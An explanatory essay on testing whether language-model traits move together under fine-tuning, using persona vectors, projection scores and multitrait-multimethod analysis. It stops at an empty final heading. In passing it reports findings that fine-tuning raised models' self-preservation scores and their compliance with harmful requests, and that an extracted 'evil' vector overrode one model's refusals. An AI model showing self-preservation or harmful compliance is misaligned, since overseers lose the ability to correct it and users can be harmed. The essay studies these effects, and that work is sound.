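# Using activation directions to test whether language model traits move together under fine-tuning

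## What it means to measure a trait from activations

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller dataset, which produces a copy with altered weights, called a variant. Developers use it to give models traits, or behavioral tendencies, such as caution, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or malice. Other traits often change along with the intended one. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, trained variants of three models on 50 example answers for each of 24 traits and scored the variants on all 24. Training a model to claim that it is sentient also raised its score for self-preservation, and training it to cooperate raised its compliance with harmful requests.

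If a model fine-tuned to flatter its users also scores higher on malice, two traits may have changed, or one habit of answering may have changed both scores. Hunter and colleagues included both explanations among their hypotheses. One hypothesis is that fine-tuning teaches a surface style (warmth, hedging, length) that happens to move the scores for some other trait. Another is that traits correspond to directions inside the model, so a push along one direction also moves the model partway along any other that points a similar way. The researchers had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 forecast the results under each hypothesis. The forecasts correlated with the measured changes at roughly 0.21 to 0.35, and no hypothesis gave forecasts that were clearly more accurate than the others. A language model's forecast is also a weak test of a mechanism.

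Co-movement means that two trait scores change together across fine-tuned variants, whatever the cause. Entanglement is co-movement that occurs because the traits share something inside the model. Scores based on the model's answers can establish co-movement but not entanglement, which is the reason to look for another way to measure traits.

### How answers can link two traits

Personality questionnaires are the oldest method. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) gave 18 models standard human tests. Each prompt contained one statement, such as "I value cooperation over competition", and a rating scale, and the researchers took the model's most probable option as its answer. The flattering variant has learned to agree, so on such a test it would agree both that it praises other people's ideas and that it enjoys getting even. Its scores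 for flattery and malice would both rise, even if its malice had not changed.

Test designers word some items in reverse to counter this, which helps against plain agreement but does little against other habits. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) reviews earlier studies in which reversing the answer options, negating items or altering the prompt but not its meaning changed models' answers. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote items about behaviors typical of language models, either as direct statements or as small scenarios with four options. Statements and scenarios aimed at the same tendency ranked the 25 models in unrelated orders (mean correlation −0.07). The models' self-reports also barely correlated with human ratings of their open-ended answers (mean correlation 0.09).

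The usual alternative is to let the model answer freely and have a second language model, the judge, score the answer. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) uses a typical judge prompt, which defines sycophancy as "excessive agreement, praise, and validation" and has the judge give a score from 0 to 100. This method has no multiple-choice options, but the judge can still be biased. Psychologists have long known that human raters show halo effects, in which a general impression of someone influences ratings that should be separate. In one 1920 example, ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63.

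Adding a second judge model only partly addresses judge bias. Hunter and colleagues had another model re-score 1,200 responses, and the two judges' scores correlated at 0.92. This rules out the quirks of a single judge, but not a bias that language models share. Contreras found a hint of such a bias. On a trait close to general helpfulness, models' self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings and at 0.18 with human ratings of the same models. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from 25 models and a single uncorrected test (p = 0.04).

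### Activations, directions and projection scores

While a model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Most work on traits reads activations from the residual stream, the vector that runs through the whole network and to which each layer adds its output. This vector has thousands of entries, so we can picture it as a point in a space with that many dimensions.

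A trait direction is a vector in this space along which researchers take a trait to increase. The projection score of an activation is its length along that direction. For an activation h and a direction v,

score = (h · v) / |v|

where h · v means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, and |v| is the length of v. In a toy space of two dimensions, the activation (3, 4) scores 3 on the direction (1, 0) and 5 on the direction (0.6, 0.8). The score has no natural unit, so only comparisons carry meaning. For fine-tuning the relevant comparison starts from the fine-tuning shift: the mean activation of the variant minus the mean activation of the original model on the same prompts. Projecting that shift onto a malice direction gives the rise in the average malice score.

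Researchers find such directions in several ways. One is to compute a persona vector, which is the model's mean activation under prompts that call for a trait minus its mean activation under prompts that call for the opposite. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) computes this vector from the answers the model writes under the two kinds of prompt, using a procedure from Chen and colleagues (2025).

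A trained probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, fit to activations with labels such as "sycophantic" and "not sycophantic". The weights of a linear probe also form a direction, the one that best separates the labeled examples.

SAE latents are the units of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained without trait labels to reconstruct each activation using only a few of its many units. After training, researchers name each latent, also called a feature, by looking at the texts that activate it.

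Measuring traits from activations is useful for the flattery question because it involves no answer options whose order could matter, no statement for an agreeable model to agree with, and no judge whose impressions could affect the score. If the sycophancy and malice scores still rise together, a habit of choosing "agree" can't explain it.

### Where prompts and behavior return

Persona vectors are directions derived using prompts and a judge model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues pair each of 20 questions with five phrasings of an instruction to show the trait, and keep only the answers that the judge scores above a threshold. They also tried other ways of eliciting the trait. Every method produced a direction that worked, but each brought out a different facet of the persona. Two laboratories that each have a "sycophancy direction" may therefore be measuring somewhat different things.

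The direction depends on how the contrasting texts differ, and they may differ in more than the trait. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge graded 175 responses, spread over seven levels of sycophancy, on seven attributes from 0 to 4. Overt flattery, over-eagerness and positive sentiment rose by about 0.83 points per level. Conformity to the user's beliefs rose by only 0.15 points per level, and not steadily, scoring 1.68 one step above neutral but 0.96 at the top level. A direction that contrasts the top of this scale with the bottom would probably capture a lot of cheerfulness and little agreement with mistaken beliefs. If a fine-tuned variant then projects higher onto that direction, the rise may mostly reflect a change in tone.

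The choice between prompts and behavior arises again when deciding which text to read the activations from. One option is the model's own answers. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), which maps the characters that models can play, averages activations over all the tokens of a response. This gives the trait a chance to appear, but the average also reflects everything else about the answer. On 18,777 ordinary responses, the map's main dimensions accounted for between 19% and 34% of the variation in activations, depending on the model. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues suspect that the rest has to do with content and syntax. If a trait direction overlaps even slightly with that remainder, the content of the answer will affect the trait score.

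Answer length and refusals can both shift the average activation even when the trait has not changed. A long answer contributes many tokens from far beyond its opening, where the text may be a list or a summary. A refusal contributes a few stock phrases that are much alike whatever the question was. If the flattering variant refuses less often than the original, its average activation on questions that invite malice will change for that reason alone. The judge prompt in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* has a separate REFUSAL label for such answers, but a plain average of activations includes them unless the researchers filter them out first. Also, once a variant has written something spiteful, its activations over those words will partly reflect the spite in the text. The projection score then repeats some of what a judge would have found in the same answer, so agreement between the two methods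 is weaker evidence than it appears.

The other option is to run the same fixed text through the original model and the variant, so that any difference in activations must come from the changed weights. Hunter and colleagues measured fine-tuning shifts this way on 50 neutral prompts. Differences in response length and refusals can't affect the comparison, but neutral text may not evoke the trait. A variant could process a request for a soup recipe exactly as the original does and still respond maliciously when a user mentions a hated colleague, so a shift of zero on neutral prompts is poor evidence that malice is unchanged. Fixed text that does contain malice has a different weakness, since it tests how the variant represents someone else's malice rather than whether the variant would write malicious text itself.

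Fixed text can also make two models look more alike than they are. Lu and colleagues ran answers written by the chat version of Gemma 2 27B through the base version (the same model before its training as an assistant) and found nearly identical main dimensions. They took this as evidence that the dimensions existed before that training. They may well be right, but some of the similarity will come from both models processing the same text.

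A compromise is to use a fixed set of prompts that invite the trait and read the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. The activation can then reflect a trait like malice without being affected by the length of the answer, but it can also reflect a refusal the model is about to make.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Psychologists faced the same problem when measuring traits in people. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that every test is a "trait-method unit", meaning that its scores vary partly because of the trait and partly because of how the trait is measured. They called the second part method variance. If two traits are measured with only one method, a correlation between them could come from a real relationship or from the shared method. Telling these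 apart requires measuring at least two traits, each with at least two methods, and tabulating all the correlations.

In an invented example, a laboratory scores each of several dozen fine-tuned variants of one model for sycophancy and malice, once by questionnaire and once by projecting activations.

| | Sycophancy, questionnaire | Malice, questionnaire | Sycophancy, activations | Malice, activations |
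|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, questionnaire | – | | | |
| Malice, questionnaire | 0.60 | – | | |
| Sycophancy, activations | 0.50 | 0.10 | – | |
| Malice, activations | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.55 | – |

Sycophancy and malice correlate at 0.60 when both are measured by questionnaire and at 0.55 when both are measured from activations, but sycophancy by questionnaire barely predicts malice by activations (0.10). If the traits themselves were closely related, that last correlation should also be fairly high. This suggests that each method adds a correlation of its own. A laboratory with only the questionnaire would see the 0.60 and report that the two traits go together.

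Campbell and Fiske set four requirements. First, measurements of the same trait by different methods should correlate, and here they do, at 0.50. Second, this correlation should be higher than the one between different traits measured by different methods, which is well below it at 0.10. Third, it should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method, but it is lower than both (0.60 and 0.55). Fourth, the pattern of correlations among traits should be the same under every method. Two traits are too few to test this, because each method gives only one correlation between them.

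We can estimate how much the methods might be adding if we assume that every score is the sum of a trait part, a method part and random error, that the trait part has the same share of the variance throughout, and that the two method parts are uncorrelated. The correlation of a trait with itself across methods is then the trait's share, 0.50. Different traits across methods correlate at that share times the true correlation between the traits, so 0.10 = 0.50 × r, and r is 0.20. Within the questionnaire, the same 0.10 plus the method's share must make 0.60, so the method's share is 0.50. For activations it is 0.45. On these assumptions, the traits are only weakly related, and most of the 0.60 comes from the questionnaire method. These shares leave the questionnaire no random error, which is unrealistic. The same numbers imply that the two methods correlate at 0.94 on the difference between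 a variant's sycophancy and malice scores, but only at 0.38 on their sum, because each method part raises or lowers both scores together and so cancels out of the difference.

Real matrices have often looked worse than this one. In one set of data that Campbell and Fiske collected, peer ratings of schoolchildren's courtesy correlated at 0.74 with peer ratings of their honesty, but at 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy.

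The table's comparisons assume that the tests are about equally reliable, since a noisy measure correlates weakly with everything. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, add that raw correlations mix the true relation with measurement error and that the original rules include no significance tests. They would estimate each trait from several indicators and test the comparisons formally. The second assumption in the algebra, that the methods have nothing in common, is more doubtful for language models. If the answer scores and the trait direction rely on the same judge and the same definition of sycophancy, some of their agreement is method variance. Campbell and Fiske treated independence as a matter of degree, with agreement between very similar methods counting as reliability and agreement between very different ones as validity. Serapio-García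 and colleagues compared one personality questionnaire with another, which is closer to a test of reliability.

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, applied the criteria to personas that language models simulate. They measured six personality facets through self-reports, scenario choices with fixed scores, and open answers scored by a judge. In 63% to 75% of tests, depending on the dataset, scores for the same facet agreed across methods more than scores for different facets did. A style that raised the scores for all six facets together would not produce that difference. They concede that the check cannot determine how much of the agreement comes from the persona and how much from a style of the underlying model.

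Campbell and Fiske noticed that a response habit one tester wants to exclude may be the trait another wants to measure. In a model fine-tuned to flatter, the habit of agreeing with questionnaire items is arguably sycophancy itself, and it is an artifact only when it affects the malice score.

### Three claims that need different evidence

When researchers write that two traits are linked, they may mean that the scores are correlated across variants, that the directions overlap, or that changing one trait changes the other. The hypothetical laboratory has established the correlation twice but still does not know why the scores move.

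Overlap is a geometric property, usually measured by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two directions divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the directions point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Computing it requires only one model and no fine-tuning. Two directions may overlap because the model uses some of the same mechanisms for both traits. They may also overlap because the texts used to extract them shared a tone. In that case the overlap is a representational artifact, an apparent link that results from how someone extracted, compared or interpreted the directions.

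The causal claim requires an intervention, commonly steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model writes and watching which behaviors change. Lu and colleagues used steering to test their reading of the main dimension in their map, which they took to run from the default assistant to other characters. Steering models away from the assistant end made them more willing to take on other identities, so the direction does affect behavior. The inference is harder for linked traits. If adding a sycophancy direction makes a model malicious, sycophancy may be the cause, or the direction may have partly represented malice from the start. The halo problem also applies here, because a judge usually scores the steered answers.

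Overlap also doesn't show which trait influences which, because cosine similarity is symmetric and influence may not be. In the experiments of Hunter and colleagues, training models to be honest and humble lowered narcissism by 0.59 on their standardized scale, while training them to be narcissistic changed honesty and humility by only −0.08. Across all pairs of traits under this kind of fine-tuning, the effect of one trait on another had a correlation of only 0.18 with the reverse effect. Some of this asymmetry could come from scores near the end of a scale or training runs of unequal strength, but overlap alone would not produce it.

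## How overlapping directions produce correlated scores

In the invented matrix above, the laboratory found a correlation of 0.55 between sycophancy and malice when it measured both from activations. Overlap between the two directions can produce a correlation this large even if training never links the traits. The correlation depends on the angle between the directions and on how the fine-tuning shifts differ across variants.

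### From fine-tuning shifts to a correlation

Let a be the sycophancy direction and b the malice direction, both scaled to length 1, and let d be the fine-tuning shift of one variant. The variant's sycophancy score rises by a · d and its malice score by b · d. The covariance of the two scores is the average product of their deviations from the mean. If m is the mean shift over all variants, those deviations are a · (d − m) and b · (d − m). In matrix notation, where ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, their product is

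aᵀ(d − m)(d − m)ᵀb

Averaging over the variants affects only the middle part, which becomes the covariance matrix S, a table of how much the shifts vary together on each pair of coordinates. The covariance of the scores is therefore aᵀSb, and the same steps give aᵀSa and bᵀSb for their variances. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

correlation = aᵀSb / √(aᵀSa · bᵀSb)

In the simplest case, the shifts are random and vary equally in every direction. S is then a constant times the identity matrix, the constant cancels, and the correlation reduces to a · b, the cosine between the directions. The toy directions used earlier, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), have a cosine of 0.6. If a variant shifts by (p, q), where p and q are independent and each have variance 1, its scores are p and 0.6p + 0.8q. Both scores have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.6, so their correlation is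 also 0.6.

The scores can correlate this way even if the traits are not entangled. Suppose the prompts for both traits made the model write theatrically, and that theatrical style accounts for 60% of the squared length of each direction and the trait itself for the other 40%. If the style and the two traits are all at right angles, a and b have a cosine of 0.6. Random fine-tuning that moves all three independently would still produce scores that correlate at 0.6. The formula would give the same number if the overlap reflected a real link between the traits.

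Overlaps this large occur in practice. *PERSONA* (2026), which adds and subtracts trait vectors to control a model's personality, reports a correlation of 0.601 between its vectors for "Nervous" and "Careless". Steering with the nervous vector changed carelessness less than nervousness, and the paper presents this as confirmation that steering stays targeted. But if 0.601 is also roughly the cosine, each unit added along one direction moves the model only about 0.6 units along the other, so a smaller side effect would be expected from geometry alone.

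*Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Ma, Zhang and Weng, 2026) calls the cosine between two persona vectors their "persona correlation" and uses it to work out when a model can express two traits at once. That use is legitimate, but the name is misleading for fine-tuned variants because the cosine is guaranteed to match the correlation between scores only when the shifts vary equally in every direction.

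### Orthogonal directions with correlated scores

Real shifts can't be spread evenly across all directions, since 24 variants can differ from each other along at most 23 directions out of thousands. Shared drift, the part of the shift that appears whatever trait was trained, makes the spread more uneven. For example, fine-tuning on short answers might make a model terser, whatever the answers are about.

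Let u be a vector of length 1 along the drift axis. Suppose that a and b are orthogonal (at right angles), that each has a cosine of 0.3 with u, and that the shifts have variance 1 in every direction plus an extra variance of 20 along u. Then S = I + 20uuᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, and

covariance = a · b + 20(a · u)(b · u) = 0 + 20 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 1.8

variance of each score = 1 + 20 × 0.3² = 2.8

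correlation = 1.8 / 2.8 ≈ 0.64

Orthogonal directions have produced a slightly higher correlation than directions with a cosine of 0.6, so a cosine of zero doesn't prove that two scores are independent. The drift can produce this correlation even when it accounts for little of the total variance. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, an extra variance of 20 is about 0.6% of the total.

The correlation can even have the opposite sign from the cosine between the two directions. If the malice direction had a cosine of −0.3 with the drift axis, the correlation would be −0.64. If a and b also had a cosine of 0.6 with each other, the correlation would be (0.6 − 1.8) / 2.8, or −0.43, so the scores would tend to move in opposite directions even though a and b point broadly the same way.

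### Constant and varying drift

S measures variation around the mean shift, so drift shared equally by every variant does not affect it. Suppose every variant moves 10 units along u, which adds 3 points to both of its scores. A laboratory comparing the variants with the original model would report that fine-tuning nearly always raises both sycophancy and malice. But the correlation across variants is still zero, because adding 3 to every score doesn't change how far each variant is from the average.

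Suppose the drift varies in size, perhaps because some variants trained for longer. Variants that drift more will then score higher on both traits. A standard deviation of about 4.5 units along u gives the variance of 20 used above, and therefore the correlation of 0.64. Training every variant on the same number of examples for the same number of steps should reduce this variation, though different datasets may still cause different amounts of drift.

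A constant drift can easily become a varying one by accident. If 24 variants all have a drift of 10, adding the original model to the plot as a 25th point, with no drift, raises the expected correlation from 0 to about 0.26.

Measured drift can be large. Hunter and colleagues found that a shared axis accounted for about half the length of each fine-tuning shift. But that figure measures the drift's average size, and the correlation depends on how much the drift varies.

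### What counts as a large cosine

The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions is a sum of d products, each typically about 1/d in size and equally likely to be positive or negative. Because the products are independent, they add up to about √d × 1/d, or 1/√d. The cosine therefore averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is about 0.017 in 3,584 dimensions. A cosine of 0.1 is about six standard deviations above that average.

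Two vectors can have a cosine far above chance even if steering with them doesn't change the model's behavior. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares vectors meant to make a model's written reasoning reflect what actually influenced its answer. In Qwen-3.5 9B, the vectors from different settings had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64, at least 15 standard deviations above chance, but steering with them had no effect on behavior.

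The random standard also assumes that vectors can point in any direction, but real activations crowd into a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.75 between random text activations in the middle layers of one model, UniAR. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports averages above 0.90 for unrelated questions in several Qwen-family models. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) estimates the baseline from 20 emotionally neutral sentences and gets 0.988 for Gemma-3. In another small model, SmolLM2, the vectors for "happy" and "sad" had a cosine of 0.322, which is 0.486 below that model's baseline of about 0.81. The two emotions are therefore unusually far apart, although 0.322 would suggest moderate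 similarity without the baseline.

These baselines are too high for persona vectors, because much of the overlap comes from a component that all activations share, which cancels when one mean activation is subtracted from another. But trait directions still overlap. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, extracted 385 trait directions from a model with 3,584 dimensions and found that two dimensions accounted for 37% and 22% of the variance among them. If the directions have similar lengths and average out near zero, the typical (root-mean-square) cosine between two of them is at least √(0.37² + 0.22²), or 0.43, which is about what random vectors would have in a space of only five or six dimensions. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore ordinary for two of these traits, even though it is 18 standard deviations above chance for random vectors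 in 3,584 dimensions.

Researchers can test whether two trait directions overlap at all by comparing them with random vectors. To test whether the two traits are specially related, they need to compare them with other pairs of traits. This second comparison can hide a real relationship, because a cause that links most traits also increases the overlap between the other pairs, which makes each link look ordinary.

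Adjusting for the baseline can also distort results. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* subtracts a separate baseline for each model and layer, which seems reasonable for comparing models. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* instead tried dividing steering effects by one minus the baseline. For Gemma-3, the divisor was 0.012, which made its already extreme results more extreme.

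### Why cosines depend on the coordinates

The directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) have a cosine of 0.28. If we double the second coordinate of every activation, the directions become (0.8, 1.2) and (0.8, −1.2), and their cosine is −0.38. If the next layer halves that coordinate before using it, the network behaves exactly as before, even though the cosine has gone from mildly positive to moderately negative.

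Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) prove a version of this for the model's output in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. The model turns a text into one vector and has another vector for each word in its vocabulary. The probability of each next word depends only on the dot products between the text vector and the word vectors. Multiplying every word vector by an invertible matrix A, and every text vector by the inverse of Aᵀ, leaves these products unchanged but can change the cosines between word vectors. The training objective depends only on the probabilities, so it does not favor one set of cosines over another.

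"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" uses coordinates in which concepts that can vary independently, such as male versus female and English versus French, are orthogonal. It calls the resulting dot product the causal inner product and estimates it with the inverse of the covariance matrix of the word vectors. This amounts to whitening the space, or rescaling it so that the variance is equal in every direction. Across 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, most pairs that should be separate were nearly orthogonal. Ordinary cosines also worked fairly well in that model, but in Gemma-2B only the causal inner product reflected meaning.

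It's unclear how far this applies to traits. Park and colleagues do not address the intermediate layers, where researchers usually look for trait directions, and their concepts are pairs of single words, which sycophancy doesn't have. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, work out which measurements stay the same under which changes of coordinates. Rotation and uniform scaling preserve cosines, but uneven stretching does not. One such stretch changes the angles between vectors inside a model's attention heads without changing its output, so they say cosines inside the heads are not a property of the model. The same stretch doesn't affect the residual stream, so it gives no reason to reject cosines there. Yao, Li and Liu would still want to see the same geometry across several training runs before treating it as more than a fact about one run.

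Their analysis also distinguishes probes from persona vectors. If one coordinate of every activation doubles, the matching entry of a persona vector doubles too, but the matching weight of a probe halves to keep the probe's answer the same. The correlation between two probe scores is therefore the same in any coordinates, even though the cosine between the probes is not. For persona vectors, both the correlation between projections and the cosine can change. In practice, the correlation between scores is only approximately independent of the coordinates for most probes, because training usually penalizes large weights and that penalty depends on the coordinates.

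### What the corrections remove

Researchers can try to correct for these problems by removing the shared axis, by orthogonalizing the directions or by whitening the space. Applied to the two worked examples, the corrections give these correlations between scores:

| Correction | Cosine 0.6, no drift | Cosine 0, varying drift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Remove the drift axis | – | −0.10 |
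| Orthogonalize b against a | 0 | 0.64 |
| Whiten using S | 0.60 | −0.09 |

Removing the drift axis means subtracting from each direction its component along u. In the drift example, this leaves two vectors with a dot product of −0.09 and a squared length of 0.91 each, so their cosine is −0.10. This side effect is worse when researchers estimate the axis by averaging the trait directions, because the remainders must then add up to zero. The average cosine among n remainders of equal length is therefore −1/(n − 1), which is −0.04 for 24 traits, −0.25 for five and −1 for two, whatever the traits are.

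Orthogonalizing means subtracting from b its part along a. This fixes the overlap example but not the drift example, where the directions were already orthogonal. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) removed the direction for an untargeted behavior from the steering vector for a targeted one at every layer. Steering with what remained still produced the untargeted behavior, at rates of up to 60%, 70% and 80% in three cases, so overlap between the extracted directions did not fully explain the link between the behaviors.

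Two traits can also stay correlated in the training examples after their directions are made orthogonal. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) orthogonalizes directions for warmth and sycophancy, then plots the training examples along them. Few examples score as warm but not sycophantic, and without more of them it is hard to learn how the model represents warmth alone.

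*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) also corrects for overlap, but does so during training. It trains its trait vectors one after another while steering with the earlier ones at varying strengths, so that the shared subspace acts as noise when each new vector is trained. This sharply reduces the cosines between vectors. The method is useful for adjusting traits separately, but it can't show that the traits were separate in the model, because it discards the shared part without testing what it was. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps the shared part. It projects its directions for five personality traits onto a subspace that the traits share, and steers with the result.

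Whitening shrinks the drift part of every vector in the drift example to about a fifth of its size, which has nearly the same effect as removing the axis. But it also makes almost anything look independent. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* repeats the analysis of Park and colleagues with words for joy and sadness, which ought to point in opposite directions, and finds them close to orthogonal. The same happened with random categories (one contained "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly") and with word vectors from an untrained model. When there are no more vectors than dimensions, whitening can make them exactly orthogonal. A few dozen trait directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would meet that condition, so their orthogonality after whitening by their own covariance would not be evidence that the traits are independent.

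All three corrections can remove a correlation that has a real common cause. Suppose u is an internal feature for playing a villain, which makes the model both more malicious and more sycophantic, and which some training sets activate strongly and others weakly. The two traits are then entangled, but S and the correlation of 0.64 are the same as before, and removing u or whitening still lowers the correlation to about −0.1. Orthogonalizing also removes a real connection in the overlap example if the cosine of 0.6 comes from mechanisms that both traits share.

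A laboratory could estimate the drift separately by training some variants on neutral data that targets no trait, varying the length of training, and then removing only the axis along which those variants move. Any correlation that remains can't be due to drift along that axis. If a correlation disappears, the result is harder to interpret, because neutral training might also weaken the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, a real change that would affect several traits. The laboratory could then steer along the removed axis to see whether sycophantic and malicious behavior both change.

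## Persona vectors and maps of many traits

How much two persona vectors overlap depends on the texts whose activations researchers average to build them. Several papers have used Chen and colleagues' method to map dozens or hundreds of traits in one model. In these maps, traits that people associate, such as calmness and dependability, often have similar directions. The similarity may come from associations the model learned from human writing, or it may be an artifact of the method.

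### The recipe for a persona vector

Lu and colleagues reused the recipe for 240 traits, from "methodical" to "bitter", in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They developed the list and a short description of each trait iteratively with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. For each trait, a language model wrote five pairs of system prompts (instructions that a model receives before the user's question). One prompt in each pair calls for the trait and the other for its opposite. For "impolite", one prompt calls for harsh answers with no softening, and the other for answers that stay respectful even when the model gives its true opinion. In response to the same request, the language model also wrote questions meant to bring out the trait without naming it, and scoring instructions for the judge.

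The model under study answered questions under both kinds of prompt, producing thousands of answers per trait. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (trait absent) to 100 (strongly present) or marked it as a refusal. Lu and colleagues kept a trait only if it had at least ten pairs of positive and negative answers with scores at least 50 points apart. They then averaged the activations over all the tokens in each set of answers and subtracted the negative mean from the positive mean. Both sets of answers come from the same questions, so the subtraction mostly removes the topics, but any differences in tone, vocabulary or length caused by the instructions remain.

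Language models describe the trait, write the prompts and score the answers before anyone uses an activation as a measurement. The descriptions alone can link two traits. For example, *PERSONA* builds vectors for both ends of the Big Five, the dimensions psychologists commonly use to describe personality (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Its description of "Careless", the low end of conscientiousness, includes being spontaneous, flexible and comfortable with improvisation. Prompts written from that description will probably produce lively, informal answers, and so will prompts for "Outgoing", which *PERSONA* describes as socially energetic and talkative.

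The recipe also fails when a model refuses to show the trait. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) applied it to 53 traits in two open-weight models. One, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, would not write positive examples for "evil", so there were no positive responses to average over. The researchers instead took the vector from a fine-tuned variant of the model. Adding it to the original model brought out the trait, although some refusals remained in the model's written reasoning.

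Geng and colleagues had the same problem with Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct. On 18 of the 54 trait scales with a morally harmful end, the model gave too few usable answers at that end when the prompt named only the trait. It gave enough on all 54 when asked to play a fictional character known for the trait. But a malice vector built from impersonations of villains will also contain other features that villains share, such as a menacing way of speaking.

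### Shifts along persona vectors after fine-tuning

Lu and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues for the finding that post-training (the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant) can push a model's character along these directions, often in unexpected ways. Lu and colleagues do not say there how accurately this movement predicts behavior. To measure that, a laboratory would train many variants of a model, project each variant's fine-tuning shift onto a persona vector, and correlate the projections with scores for the variants' answers.

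Zeng and colleagues transferred an evil vector from a fine-tuned variant to the original model, which indirectly supports such predictions. The vector would change the original model's behavior if both models represent the trait in roughly the same place. But this result covers only one trait in one model, and it shows that a direction affects behavior without showing that the size of a shift predicts the size of a behavioral change.

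Even accurate predictions for single traits would not explain why two traits move together. If the malice and sycophancy vectors overlap and every variant moves only along the malice vector, projections onto either vector will predict malicious behavior equally well. The laboratory therefore needs to check that the malice projection predicts malice better than the sycophancy projection does. This check applies Campbell and Fiske's requirement to directions.

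### Maps of hundreds of traits

Researchers who have many persona vectors from one model can look for the main ways the vectors differ, usually with principal component analysis. This method finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation, and so on. In Lu and colleagues' maps of 240 traits, the first four components account for 70% of the variation in Gemma and Qwen, and the first seven account for 70% in Llama.

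In Gemma and Qwen, the first component runs from "calm", "methodical" and "conscientious" to "edgy" and "mercurial". In Llama it runs from "diplomatic" and "supportive" to "flippant" and "petty". The three models still arrange the traits along it similarly, with correlations above 0.81 for every pair. The second component separates analytical from intuitive traits in Qwen and Llama, and terse from expansive ones in Gemma. The third runs roughly from approachable to erudite. Lu and colleagues interpret the first component as similarity to the assistant character, because one end has traits a developer would want in an assistant and the other has traits that training discourages.

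The agreement between the three models makes an accident of one model's training unlikely. The agreement could still come from the method, because all three sets of vectors were made with the same trait descriptions and the same kind of prompts. If the prompts for "mercurial" and "edgy" both encourage exclamation marks and abrupt changes of subject, the two vectors will overlap in every model that follows instructions.

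Geng and colleagues compared their map with one made from human judgments, which do not depend on the prompts. The judgments come from an online quiz in which 3.4 million people rated fictional characters on scales such as "cowardly" to "brave". For each pair of scales, the researchers calculated how strongly the average ratings correlated across 2,000 characters, and how strongly the model's two corresponding trait vectors correlated. Across all 73,920 pairs of the 385 scales, the human and model values correlated at 0.765. Randomly reassigning the model's traits 10,000 times never produced a correlation that high.

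Synonyms explain only a little of this. A model that represents "kind" and "nice" as near-synonyms will match human ratings on that pair even if it captures little about character. After Geng and colleagues removed pairs from the same cluster of near-synonyms, about a fifth of the total, the correlation was still 0.708. Removing the largest component from every vector left a correlation of 0.614, so a single dominant component doesn't explain it either.

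The two largest components in their map concern intellect ("knowledgeable" versus "ignorant") and warmth ("warm" versus "cold"). In 1968, psychologists found the same two dimensions in human judgments of trait words. Calmness and conscientiousness come first in Lu and colleagues' map, but part of this difference must come from the choice of traits. For example, adding twenty near-synonyms of "calm" to a list would enlarge the component that contains calmness without any change to the model.

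*PERSONA* has only ten vectors but gives cosines for particular pairs:

| Pair of vectors | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Calm and dependable | 0.751 |
| Outgoing and careless | 0.635 |
| Nervous and careless | 0.601 |
| Calm and careless | −0.714 |

These values are large even for trait vectors. *PERSONA* found that its vectors worked best at layer 20 of Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, the same model and layer that Geng and colleagues used for their map. The typical size of a cosine in that map is at least 0.43, by the earlier estimate. The comparison is rough because the two projects used different prompts, but it suggests that the vectors for calm and dependable overlap more than most pairs do.

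### Learned stereotypes or shared wording

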